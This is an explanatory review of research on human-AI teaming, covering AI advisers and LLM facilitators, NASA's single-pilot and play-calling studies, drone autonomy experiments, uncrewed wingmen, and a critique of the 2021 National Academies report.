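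Six research groups each built an adviser. The advisers started without the victims' locations but had access to every player's actions, markers and field of view. If the transporter sees a critical victim and leaves without placing a marker, and the room has never been in the medic's view, an adviser can infer that the medic probably doesn't know about the victim and prompt the transporter to tell the medic. Some advisers made such inferences with Bayesian models, which update the probability of each possible belief as evidence comes in, and others used neural networks.

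Bendell and colleagues analysed data from 113 teams, of which 84 had an AI adviser, 14 had a human adviser and 15 had none. In the second of two 17-minute missions, they found no reliable overall effect of advisers on the mission score (p = 0.382), but the effect depended on the team. Weak teams, which had done poorly on earlier tests of both task skills and social skills, gained about as much from an AI adviser as from a human one. Strong teams may have done slightly worse with an AI adviser than with none.

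That analysis excluded teams with mixed profiles, which left just over 50. If these were spread evenly across the conditions, only about four weak teams had no adviser. The claim that AI advisers rescue weak teams therefore rests on a comparison with very few teams, and that comparison pools six quite different agents.

Teams without an adviser lost more time to people getting trapped in unsafe rooms (p = 0.005). This result is more specific and more relevant to coordination. The engineer knows which rooms are dangerous and the others need to know before they walk in, so the time lost is a fairly close measure of whether information reached the right person in time.

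### Thirty-eight cheers in fifteen minutes

Identifying what a team needs doesn't help much if the adviser buries that information in other messages. Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, sorted the advisers' messages by content. About 30% were motivational, 6.5% reported on the state of the mission, and only 3.2% shared information such as the location of a shortcut. During one rescue mission, a team received the message "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes and another compliment 11 times, or about one encouraging message every 18 seconds.

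Teams whose messages included a larger share of information had higher scores (a correlation of 0.32), as did those with a larger share of status reports (0.25). Teams with a larger share of motivational messages had lower scores (−0.24). Williams and colleagues say that motivation harmed performance, and constant encouragement may well be distracting, but an adviser might also send more encouragement to a team that is already struggling. The shares are also linked, because a larger share of motivational messages means a smaller share of other messages.

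Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, reanalysed the transcripts from this study. They grouped teams by what the members talked about and tracked how each team moved between groups during a mission. Teams with each of the six AI advisers moved differently from unadvised teams, but teams with human advisers did not differ detectably from them (p = 0.31). This suggests that the AI advisers changed how people talked, though the test treats many movements by the same few teams as independent.

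It is less clear whether the changes were improvements. With the best adviser by this measure, from the University of Southern California, teams moved toward better-scoring patterns after 32.5% of interventions and toward worse ones after 20%. Out of 80 interventions, that is 26 and 16, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance. Its teams also tended to start with worse patterns, so they had more room to improve.

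Jalal-Kamali and colleagues attribute this imbalance to stronger teams ending up in some conditions, especially the one with no adviser. They may be right, but they judged a team's quality from conversations held while the advisers were giving advice. Poor advice could therefore have made some of these teams look weak.

### Giving a language model a job

NeoCITIES and ASIST's third study predate the current generation of language models, which can discuss almost anything in ordinary English. A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs a surrounding program to hold a role on a team. That program gives the model a description of its role and a written view of the task, stores some memory, and sets a rule for when the model acts or sends a message.

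In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), each agent has a scratchpad for notes, a channel that broadcasts messages to its teammates, and a history of its last eight observations and actions.

A synthetic drone pilot could work the same way. The program would describe the pilot's job to the model, then show it the altitude, airspeed and any new chat messages at each step. Suppose the navigator sends the limits for KEL more than eight steps before the aircraft gets close. If the model didn't copy the limits to its scratchpad, it no longer has them and has to ask for them. To the navigator, this would look much like the ACT-R pilot's habit of asking questions, even though the language model understood the message when it arrived.

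Language models mostly solve the problem of understanding what teammates write in their own words. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 followed discussions among groups of three strangers, who wrote however they liked, including messages such as "What are y'all's exceptionals for A?" The model summarised the discussions and responded to them as they happened. The researchers didn't separately measure how accurately it understood the messages, but the groups did better with its help, which would be surprising if it had often misread them.

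### A rule for when to speak

The groups in this experiment had to choose the best of three job candidates, each of whom had ten ratings. Every member saw the same four ratings for each candidate, plus two that the others didn't see. The private ratings were arranged so that each member's information favored a different candidate, and a group could identify the best one only by pooling its members' information. The task is a little like the drone crew's, but the members all had the same job, and the model was a facilitator that they could ignore.

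Córdova and colleagues gave the facilitator an explicit procedure for deciding when to write:

1. Every ten seconds, the system checks for new messages.
2. If there are any, GPT-5 scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, and arguing for an alternative.
3. If the highest score is above 70, GPT-5 writes that message. Otherwise it stays silent.
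4. If somebody has written in the meantime, the system discards the message and starts again.

The last step prevents the facilitator from interrupting with an outdated message. It would be a poor rule for a pilot, because in a busy chat the model might never send anything, including a warning.

Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate. This rose to 26 of 46 (56.5%) when a facilitator wrote to the whole group, and was the same when it wrote privately to each member. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The facilitator could plausibly have multiplied the odds of success by anything from 1.15 to 6.

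Better sharing of information may explain only part of the gain. On average, groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3 of the six private ratings for the right candidate, while groups with no facilitator mentioned 1.7. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, not reliably more than groups with none, yet they chose correctly as often as groups with a shared facilitator. Both kinds of facilitator made groups much more likely to agree. Because a group counted as correct only if all three members picked the right candidate, the facilitators could also have raised the success rate simply by getting more groups to agree.

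Córdova and colleagues report more messages of agreement with both kinds of facilitator, but no reliable change in how often people asked for information or contributed specific facts.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), had a less encouraging result. It involved 1,475 people in 281 groups, some of which had the older model GPT-4o as their facilitator. The model got the least active members to participate more, and the groups it facilitated shared more information but did not make reliably better decisions. Human facilitators had no reliable effect on decisions either, so the model's abilities may not have been the problem. The newer result may be better because of the model, the timing rule or the task, and comparing the two experiments can't separate these explanations.

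Together, the two experiments show that a language model in an unhurried text discussion can follow a sensible rule about when to speak. Neither experiment varied the timing while keeping the messages the same, so it isn't clear how much the rule contributed to the results. A drone crew would be a harder test, because a message about altitude that arrives 30 seconds late may be useless.

### Knowing who needs what

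There is least evidence for the ability that the ACT-R pilot most obviously lacked, which is working out what a teammate knows or needs. In the hiring experiment, the researchers deliberately withheld the candidates' ratings from the facilitator. It could detect that somebody had gone quiet, but not that this person held the fact that would change everyone's mind. A pilot with the same limitation in the drone crew could detect that the photographer hadn't written for two minutes, but not that the photographer needed the aircraft above 3,000 feet.

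*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* evaluates 13 language models in a world where agents have to explore, craft objects and work together, and where no agent can see everything. The models performed worse with several agents than in a single-agent version of the task, so coordination added difficulty beyond the task itself. Their only teammates were other models. Human teammates might be more forgiving, or might make coordination harder by being less consistent.

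GPT-5's successors may be much better at tracking what each teammate knows and needs. A fair test would give the model information that one person needs and another doesn't, and measure whether it tells the right person in time. The drone simulator's display failures would suit this test because they change who needs what mid-mission. The facilitator experiment had no such failures, so it can't show how well a crew with a language model would recover from one.

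### Fluent speech and the label "AI"

People may also coordinate badly with a machine that speaks fluently. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), crews of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality, with each member controlling one kind of movement. In some crews, the researchers told two members that the third was an AI called Alice. Alice was actually a trained human expert who had a human's command of English and knew the task better than the participants did.

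Crews with Alice still passed fewer rings than crews of three ordinary participants, and they talked less. The humans in these crews also used their controls more, as if trying to compensate for a partner they didn't trust. Qin and colleagues suggest that talking less contributed to the lower scores, but this can't fully explain them, because Alice's crews also did worse in trials where nobody was allowed to speak.

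A serious weakness of the comparison is that the researchers ran all 10 human-only crews first and then recruited new people for the 12 crews with Alice, so the groups may have differed in other ways. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes a design that could help separate an agent's behaviour from its label. Participants work in groups of three, in which one or two members may be AI agents with a supportive or a contrarian personality, and afterwards report which teammates they thought were human.

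Effective communication with a language model may also differ from effective communication with a person. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compares human-human and human-AI pairs making advertisements. In human-human pairs, more task-focused talk was associated with lower productivity (a coefficient of −4.19). In human-AI pairs, the coefficient was 4.69 higher, making it slightly positive (0.50). For text quality, the coefficient was −0.42 in human-human pairs and 0.33 in human-AI pairs.

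These associations were found in pairs making advertisements, a task very different from flying a drone. But they raise a problem for measures such as the anticipation ratio, which treat a question as a sign that a teammate failed to anticipate something. If an agent answers immediately and correctly, asking it may take less time than reading a stream of updates that it volunteers. A photographer who gets the altitude from a language-model pilot within a second of asking loses very little time, even though the question lowers the crew's ratio of pushes to pulls.

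## Agents in cockpits and uncrewed wingmen

In the drone simulator, the agent has a job that nobody else on the crew can do. Designers of real aircraft have been more cautious. They usually put one person in command and let software do parts of that person's work, so the person coordinates with the software mostly by giving it directions and checking its results.

The idea of a software crew member is older than the drone experiments. The US began a programme called the Pilot's Associate in 1985 to build an "electronic crewmember" for combat aircraft, and Britain, France and Germany had similar projects. Taylor and Reising (1995), in *The Human-Electronic Crew*, report on a workshop where the builders of these systems met the aircrew who would fly with them. The aircrew didn't object to an electronic crew member as long as it never surprised them and they were always in charge. The software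 designers said many of the parts existed but nobody had put them together.

Group Captain G. A. Miller of the Royal Air Force told the workshop that he wanted people in charge. As a squadron commander, he had let his Tornado crews fly low through bad weather on terrain-following radar because the pilot could monitor and override the system, and he would not have trusted the electronics alone. He wanted the computer to do the routine flying while the human fought the battle. That arrangement depends on pilots noticing a fault in time, and Miller worried that younger pilots had learned to trust automatic systems over their own judgement.

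### From two pilots to one

NASA began working on human-autonomy teaming while studying whether an airliner could fly with one pilot instead of two. The second pilot shares the work and acts as a backup. To replace both functions, NASA considered more onboard automation and help from people on the ground. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes the six experiments that followed.

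In the first, ten two-pilot crews dealt with situations that forced them to divert, both sitting together and at separate stations. When the pilots were apart, they became less certain who had control of the aircraft, whether the other was entering an altitude, and whether a change had already gone into the flight computer. In a shared cockpit, pilots can see much of this or confirm it with a nod. Both pilots were human, so the separation caused the trouble. This is good reason to think a synthetic pilot's unannounced climbs would cause problems for professional crews as well as students.

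NASA then gave 18 crews a video link, shared charts and indicators showing who was responsible for what. With the indicators, the crews spent more time communicating and shared more information relevant to their decisions. However, ground staff helping one captain stopped rerouting other aircraft around storms. That is a problem because flying with one pilot saves money only if each person on the ground can look after several aircraft.

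The researchers therefore automated more of the ground station. They added a planner that ranks airports for an aircraft that has to divert. One participant couldn't tell whether the planner prioritized weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgement.

Complaints like this led to NASA's three tenets, mentioned earlier, of two-way communication, transparency and operator-directed division of work. In NASA's later version, the operator also takes the final action. NASA modeled all three on crew resource management, the teamwork training that airlines adopted after several accidents in which the crew was at fault. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, extends that training to software. Shively's later list of principles, in *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)* (2021), adds shared situation awareness and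 meaningful human control.

Letting the operator reassign work is the largest departure from the drone crew, where each member's job is fixed.

### Calling a play

NASA put the tenets into practice with plays. The operator names a manoeuvre or procedure and the software fills in the details, much as a quarterback's call tells each player where to run. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, give the example of a passenger who falls ill:

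1. The operator on the ground selects the Medical Emergency play.
2. A checklist appears, with the operator's tasks in white and the software's in blue.
3. The planner ranks airports, giving extra weight to medical care and arrival time.
4. Cheyenne comes out on top because it has a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre is further from the runway.
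5. If the operator thinks that arrival time matters more, they can raise its weight and run the planner again.
6. Once there is agreement on an airport, the operator sends the route to the pilot, who asks air traffic control for approval.

The fifth step, two-way communication, is fairly limited. The operator can change the weight on each factor, but the planner can't consider a factor that its designers left out. When the drone crew's pilot and photographer negotiate an altitude, either can bring up a new factor.

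Brandt and colleagues tested the system with four airline dispatchers and two pilots. Each participant followed up to 30 simulated aircraft for 50 minutes and handled about six diversions, once with the teaming features and once without. The planner was available both times, but without the features it had no adjustable weights or table of factors, and the checklist was on paper.

On a nine-point scale, participants' confidence that they had chosen appropriate diversions averaged 7.8 with the features and 6.3 without (p = 0.01). Their agreement that the planner's recommendations were acceptable averaged 6.7 with the features and 5.3 without, but with six people that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). All six preferred the station with the features.

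Participants could be more confident without choosing better, and they could see which version was the improved one. Brandt and colleagues also switched on all the features together, so the results can't show which tenet helped. Participants were still reluctant to let the planner decide for them, and one said it needed "some TLC to be trusted".

A later trial in the NASA series raises more doubt about how much the features help. Twelve airline pilots completed three flight simulator scenarios with the features and three without. They again preferred having the features, but their ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ with and without them. Yet Battiste and colleagues write in their summary that pilots reported less workload, and that the features increase trust when it is appropriate and reduce it when it isn't. The workload claim may come from the pilots' comments.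 The trust claim would need evidence that trust rose when the planner was right and fell when it was wrong, which the comparison of ratings doesn't provide.

There is better evidence that giving people reasons affects what they do. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which people complied twice as often with a planner's recommendations to reroute a drone when they could see the reasons for them. Greater compliance is an improvement only if the planner is usually right, or if the reasons help people recognise when it is wrong.

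Plays are especially useful when one person is responsible for more vehicles than they could steer themselves. IMPACT, a control station that the Air Force Research Laboratory developed with other military laboratories, lets an operator direct a dozen simulated air, ground and surface vehicles to defend a base. If a guard reports something suspicious at a gate, the operator calls a play to inspect the gate, and the software proposes a vehicle and a route. The operator can accept the plan or change it, for example by choosing another vehicle, but doesn't have to fly or drive anything.

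NASA tested a smaller system of this kind with four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues gave ten certified drone pilots plays for returning to base, landing immediately, and passing one drone's remaining route to another. In half the trials, an assistant also showed a risk score from 0 to 100, explained changes in the score if the pilot typed "why", and recommended a play once the score reached 50.

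The assistant made no significant difference to performance, workload, situation awareness or trust. With ten participants, the study could detect only a large effect, and workload was low even without the assistant, which left little to reduce. Still, the assistant gave information before anyone asked, as researchers had wanted the synthetic pilot to do. This probably helps less when the operator can already see the problem on a screen and has time to deal with it.

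### One operator and four drones

Play-calling does not specify how much of each decision the software should make. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, tested this by teaming one person with four simulated drones. The drones flew themselves along four routes and photographed possible targets. The team had to mark each target as friendly, enemy or neutral, and the person then chose a convoy route with no enemies.

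In the manual condition, the drones found targets but did not suggest what they were. In the advice condition, a message such as "Maverick thinks this is a FRIENDLY" appeared, and the person had to enter the answer. In the consent condition, the drone filled in the answer and the person confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drone filled in and confirmed the answer, and the person could correct it afterwards.

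The analysis covered 41 people, who each flew one five-minute mission under each of the four conditions, in varying order. The researchers counted 26 targets per mission, or about one every 12 seconds. The drones missed two and, except in the manual condition, mislabelled another two.

| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
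| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Accuracy, workload and stress were reliably better with consent and veto than with manual and advice, and consent and veto did not differ reliably from each other. Moving from manual to consent raised accuracy by a little over one target per mission. If the score counts all 26 targets, the drones alone would have classified 22 correctly, or about 85%, which is close to what people achieved without help. So people and drones together did somewhat better than either alone.

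The advice and consent conditions gave people the same information, but only consent reduced their workload. One participant explained that with advice they still had to check each picture, so it felt like the manual condition. An agent that offers an opinion but takes over none of the work adds to what its teammate has to read.

Rebensky and colleagues recommend consent over veto for identifying targets, mainly because people using veto corrected fewer of the drones' mislabels and found fewer of the targets the drones had missed. This fits how poorly the drone crews responded to the hijacking, when nothing prompted anyone to check the pilot's reports. A five-minute mission may understate the problem, since people probably check less as an uneventful shift goes on.

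The researchers also report that fewer people chose a wrong route with advice and consent, but this evidence is much weaker. Even the largest gap, four people against none, would arise by chance about one time in eight.

Their findings on trust are hard to interpret too. Trust ratings did not differ reliably between the conditions (p = 0.262). Rebensky and colleagues treated manual photographs as a sign of distrust, and these were most common with advice and consent. But people might also take photographs because they have time to look for targets that the drones missed, which is good teamwork. The researchers excluded six people with extreme trust ratings or unusual numbers of manual photographs, and these may have been the people whose trust affected their behaviour most.

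### AI-flown fighters and uncrewed wingmen

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. In 2023, agents built with machine learning flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the agents off, so they related to the software much as Miller's Tornado crews did to their radar. The flights tested whether an agent could fly a fighter in close combat, which is taskwork, but not whether it could work with another pilot.

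The U.S. Air Force wants its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed jets, to fly alongside crewed fighters and work with their pilots. In June 2026, it awarded production contracts for two models, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually field about 1,000, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

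In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot took control of an FQ-44 in flight, the first time a fighter pilot had controlled a Collaborative Combat Aircraft from the cockpit (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who gave the drone high-level directives. F-22 pilots will be the first to do this job from the air, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026).

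The other model had begun flying with crewed fighters by September, but actual teaming trials were still to come (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). The Air Force was preparing to use an exercise called Emerald Flag for those trials. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) calls the exercise a completely new opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* links it to progress in the drones' autonomy software.

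In November, the drones used Hivemind, software from the company Shield AI, to fly in formation with one another for the first time and to carry out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). If drones can coordinate among themselves, a pilot may be able to direct them as a group. That should reduce how many instructions the pilot has to give, but it could make it harder to see which drone has misinterpreted an instruction.

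These flights show that a pilot can direct a drone from a fighter and that several drones can fly together, but not how much attention this takes, what the pilot stops doing meanwhile, or whether the pilot trusts the drone to the right degree. Public evidence on those questions still comes mainly from simulators. In *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, Midwood (2026) expects pilots to do less direct flying and more mission command and supervision of autonomous aircraft. The paper proposes software that estimates a pilot's fatigue and workload and adjusts its help to match, but it has no data on whether this works. Midwood warns that if the system infers overload and abruptly takes control, it could startle the pilot and lose their trust. The aircrew at the 1994 workshop had much the same worry about surprises.

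The Air Force's way of buying the software could make teamwork harder. It buys the software separately from the aircraft, has a pool of six approved suppliers, and requires a common architecture so that it can update a program quickly or move it to another aircraft. It plans to choose a main supplier for the first batch by summer 2027. Competition may well produce better software, but a pilot who has learned how one supplier's drone reacts to a directive can't assume that another's will react the same way. An update could also make the pilot's mental model of a drone less accurate, even if it improves the drone's flying.

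The Air Force will also pay the full licence fee only if the software meets pilots' needs, which it will judge partly by their feedback. That feedback is useful, but NASA's pilots preferred teaming features that made no measurable difference to their workload or awareness. The Air Force will need to measure performance as well, or it may pay the full fee for software that pilots like but that doesn't help them do better.

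### People on board with an AI pilot

*Human AI Collaboration*, by Agbeyibor, describes research much closer to the drone crew, using simulated aircraft in which the AI is the pilot and the people on board have other jobs and no pilot training. In one study, ten people with medical training looked after a newborn baby during an evacuation flight. They completed their missions, but made more errors as the scenarios became more complex. They asked for a clearer view of the AI's reasoning, for the AI to be trained on the medical side of the flight, and for a way to speak to it. They wanted speech because they needed their hands for the patient, so the text chat used by the drone crew would suit them poorly.

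In another study, an AI pilot flew the aircraft while an analyst had to classify all the ships in an area and avoid armed enemies. One version of the pilot always accepted the analyst's waypoints, while another could refuse them. Analysts became more frustrated when the pilot refused. They were most aware of the situation with a version that suggested changes to the search pattern, which they could accept or reject, perhaps because judging a suggestion makes people look at the map. Trust ratings were not significantly related to mission performance, but missions went worse when workload was high.

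These results are preliminary. Agbeyibor (2024), in *Joint ISR Collab with Autonomous Pilots*, acknowledges that the design limited comparisons between the AI's modes and that the mix of participants was uneven. Participants wanted to keep their authority while receiving help. They liked fully controlling navigation while the AI helped deal with the range of enemy weapons, which left them free to plan further ahead.

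An AI pilot that never refuses is less frustrating and easier to command, but it is a worse safeguard, since the analyst may not realise that a waypoint leads past an armed ship. The drone crew's rules mostly avoid this trade-off because a human pilot is supposed to refuse a photographer's request that breaks the navigator's altitude limit. Refusals from an AI pilot might be more acceptable if it gave its reason and offered an alternative, as crew members do when they negotiate.

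### Supervision, teamwork and what carries over

Most of these arrangements are closer to supervisory control than to the drone crew. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, write that human-autonomy teaming systems let people delegate tasks while keeping overall control of the mission, which is nearly a description of supervision. Rebensky and colleagues call their drones teammates but expect the human to act as a supervisor. In their experiment, the drones could complete their routes whether or not the person acted. Participants' ratings of how actively the team coordinated hardly varied, from 3.21 to 3.38 on a four-point scale, although the drones' share of the decisions changed greatly.

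The operator of NASA's ground station supervises the planner, which only makes recommendations, but is a teammate of the airline captain, because the operator and captain must agree before a flight diverts. The analyst and the AI pilot also depend on each other, since the analyst can't fly and the AI pilot can't finish the mission without the analyst's classifications.

An uncrewed wingman could be supervised by the pilot or work as a teammate, depending on the mission, and the two arrangements can alternate within one flight. If an F-22 pilot sends a drone to search an area and waits for its report, the pilot is supervising it. If the pilot flies into danger relying on the drone to detect or block an attack, the drone may also depend on the pilot to decide whether to fire or withdraw. They are then interdependent, even though only the pilot is in command.

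The drone crew's results are most likely to apply to cockpit agents and uncrewed wingmen that work under similar conditions. The confusion between NASA's separated pilots suggests that any agent acting out of sight has to report what it has done. People will probably also miss unannounced errors in the air, as they did in the drone simulator and with Rebensky's drones. Training pilots to compare an agent's reports with an independent display therefore seems worthwhile for working with wingmen too.

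The measures of coordination transfer less well. The coordination score requires three specialists who exchange information in a fixed order, and a pilot directing a drone has no equivalent of the navigator and photographer. The anticipation ratio would also mislead, because a directive is neither a push nor a pull in the researchers' sense, and an automatic position report shouldn't count as anticipation by the drone. Determinism could be calculated for any message log, but steady automatic reports would raise it, and the increase would have little to do with teamwork.

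Trust may matter more in the air than in the simulator, where the crew had no alternative to the synthetic pilot. A fighter pilot could give an unreliable drone an easier job, keep it at a distance or send it home. So the weak links between trust and performance in these simulations are poor evidence that trust won't matter with real wingmen.

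## The 2021 National Academies report and the dispute over the word teammate

Five years before the Air Force ordered its uncrewed wingmen, it asked for outside advice on how well researchers understood people working with AI. The request came from the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing, which was particularly concerned about the state of the research. The National Academies appointed a committee of 11 experts, who started in May 2021 and had nine months to report. They reviewed the literature but ran no experiments. They held a two-day online workshop that July and did the rest of their work in online meetings.

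People cite the report, *Human-AI Teaming*, with two different dates because the National Academies released a prepublication copy, marked as uncorrected proofs, in 2021 and the finished version in 2022. Mica Endsley chaired the committee. Nancy Cooke and Nathan McNeese, who had run the drone experiments, were members, and Jamie Gorman, who helped develop the coordination score, was one of nine outside reviewers.

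The Air Force wanted the advice for multi-domain operations, in which forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace act together. Teams in these operations are much larger and more scattered than a drone crew, and their members may change during an operation.

### Four conditions and a human in charge

People generally assume that a mixed team will do better than humans or AI alone. In the National Academies committee's judgement, it won't unless the humans can do four things:

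1. understand and predict what the AI does
2. trust it to an appropriate degree
3. make accurate decisions based on what it tells them
4. control it in time and in an appropriate way

The committee presents the four conditions as necessary, not sufficient, so a team could meet all of them and still do worse than its members would alone. All four concern the humans, and none requires the AI to know what its teammates need. Not knowing this was the ACT-R pilot's most obvious weakness. Someone supervising an automated chemical plant would need the same four abilities, so the list doesn't distinguish teamwork from supervisory control.

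The drone crew falls short on the fourth condition almost by design, since only the pilot can fly the aircraft.

The committee believed that humans should generally have authority over the AI. Its ethical reason was that people are legally and morally accountable for their actions, and its practical reason was that people work better when they are highly engaged. The practical reason supports keeping people actively involved more than it supports giving them final authority. In Rebensky and colleagues' experiment, people who could veto their drones' decisions had full authority, but they corrected fewer mistakes than people who had to confirm each decision.

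One committee member, Cleotilde Gonzalez, is still studying when human-AI teams are useful. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for the conditions under which a human-AI team outperforms both people alone and AI alone. Outperforming AI alone gets harder as AI improves, because a person who helps a weak system may only slow down a strong one.

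### Seven gaps and 57 objectives

In its chapter on teamwork, the National Academies committee listed seven things that researchers didn't know, or knew little about:

- whether models of human teams, or of people working with animals, suit human-AI teams at all
- how teams work when they last a long time, are spread out and keep changing
- how to assemble such teams, including who does what and who can cover for whom
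- how to keep goals aligned in a complex team
- what language people and AI could use in place of ordinary language
- how AI can learn to coordinate across complex teams, which people also find difficult
- what goes wrong with an agent that can predict its teammates' behaviour but has no theory of mind

The drone experiments do not fill the second gap. Like most earlier team research, they studied strangers in fixed roles, usually for a single day.

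The committee turned gaps like these into 57 research objectives, which cover models and measures, team processes, situation awareness, transparency, interaction, trust, bias, training, and how organisations develop and test systems. It sorted them into near-term (1 to 5 years, a period now almost over), mid-term (6 to 10) and far-term (10 to 15) priorities.

Two of the objectives propose new measures, which the National Academies report defines fairly precisely. The first is the time an AI system takes to resolve uncertainty about the situation, its role or a changed plan. The committee wanted researchers to compare this with the time available:

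uncertainty ratio = time to resolve the uncertainty / time available

Suppose the drone is 100 seconds from KEL when the photographer asks for more altitude without naming a target. If the synthetic pilot takes 60 seconds to find out that the request is about KEL, the ratio is 0.6 and only 40 seconds remain for the climb. If it takes 10 seconds, the ratio is 0.1. The committee thought the highest acceptable value should be much less than 1.

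This ratio is a useful correction to measures that record only whether an agent eventually gets the right answer. But an agent that guesses immediately would have a ratio close to zero, so researchers also need to record whether it guessed right. The ratio also depends on the humans. If the pilot asks the navigator which target the photographer meant, most of the 60 seconds may be spent waiting for the navigator to answer.

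The second measure is the over-promise rate:

over-promise rate = situations in which the AI falls short of expectations / all relevant situations involving the AI

Suppose a crew expects its synthetic pilot to understand ordinary chat, and the pilot misreads a message at three of a mission's 12 targets. The rate of broken expectations is 3/12, or 0.25 per target. If two of those messages contained abbreviations, and the experimenters had warned the crew that the pilot couldn't read abbreviations, only one failure would break an expectation. The rate would fall to about 0.08 with the same software.

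The committee intended this, and gave the example of an old-fashioned watch, which people trust because it tells the time, although a smartwatch can do far more. But a designer can reduce the failure rate to zero by promising nothing, so a low rate is good only if the system is also useful. The committee also wanted to count the variety of failures as well as their number, but gave no rule for combining the two.

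Still, broken expectations can cause lasting distrust. In one military trial, service members immediately distrusted a poorly tested AI prototype and made little use of it. They still distrusted it after two weeks of use and several software patches.

The Navy wanted a shorter list than 57. It brought together 23 human factors specialists and computer scientists, plus three serving sailors, at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, and they settled on five priorities:

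| Period | Priority |
|---|---|
| Near term | Measures of how effective a human-AI team is |
| Near term | Testbeds for studying such teams |
| Mid term | Ways for people and AI to share tasks |
| Far term | AI that is aware of its human teammates |
| Far term | Development groups that combine several disciplines |

The workshop selected priorities from the committee's list and added one, on sharing tasks, from its own discussion. It put awareness of human teammates in the far term because of the technical difficulty, and mixed development groups there because of the organisational difficulty. The second choice is a little odd, since hiring a human factors specialist requires no new technology and would probably help with the first four priorities.

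### What has changed since 2021

The committee argued for human-AI teams partly because of AI's limits. The National Academies report lists four, which the committee expected to change over time. AI was brittle outside the situations covered by its programming or training data. It handled noisy images and natural language poorly. It had hidden biases. It also had no model of causation, so it couldn't predict events, simulate the effects of an action or reflect on past actions.

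The point about language is out of date. The ACT-R pilot needed a template to understand an altitude limit, but *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Google put into more than 20 of its own working teams for five months. It followed the teams' chats and documents, summarised discussions, filed software bugs and scheduled meetings that nobody had requested.

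The claim about causation no longer holds either. Current agents break a broad objective into steps and carry them out across databases, code and documents. They could hardly do this without some ability to predict each step's effect and notice when one fails.

The evidence on brittleness is more mixed. The committee thought AI would remain inadequate in most novel situations for the foreseeable future. That was far too pessimistic about work with text and software, but Google's agent had trouble with its teams' unwritten rules, and an enemy trying to deceive a system is a harder test than a colleague with odd habits. Hidden bias remains a problem because a more capable model isn't necessarily easier to inspect.

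These changes make it less urgent to invent a special language for people and AI. But the committee also argued for one because ordinary language is ambiguous even to a perfect reader, a problem that better language models don't solve. Military crews use signals and brevity codes with one another for the same reason.

The committee's findings about people have held up better. People find it hard to stay alert while automation works well, are slow to understand the problem when it fails, and tend to repeat its errors when its advice is wrong. These problems also occur with capable automation, and a system that fails once a month may be harder to monitor than one that fails every hour.

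The committee also reasoned that people would have to do substantial parts of many tasks because AI couldn't handle novelty. As AI gets better at handling it, the case for keeping people on the team has to rest more on accountability.

### A coach that was a person

The National Academies committee used the drone experiments as its main example of how an agent can communicate adequately and still coordinate badly. According to the report, the synthetic pilot didn't anticipate its teammates' needs, so they had to ask for information, which delayed work on the targets. The teammates then picked up the pilot's habits, and coordination "ultimately broke down across the team".

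This claim goes beyond what the data support. Crews with the agent were slow to process their targets, but they asked few questions, their mission scores were not clearly lower, and the evidence that people copied the agent is weak.

The committee makes a clearer mistake in the next paragraph, where it writes that the same study found a synthetic teammate could model good coordination and "subtly coach" the team. In the 2016 evaluation, the trained researcher did this as the pilot. Cooke and colleagues had suggested that an expert synthetic teammate could do the same, and the committee reported this suggestion as a finding.

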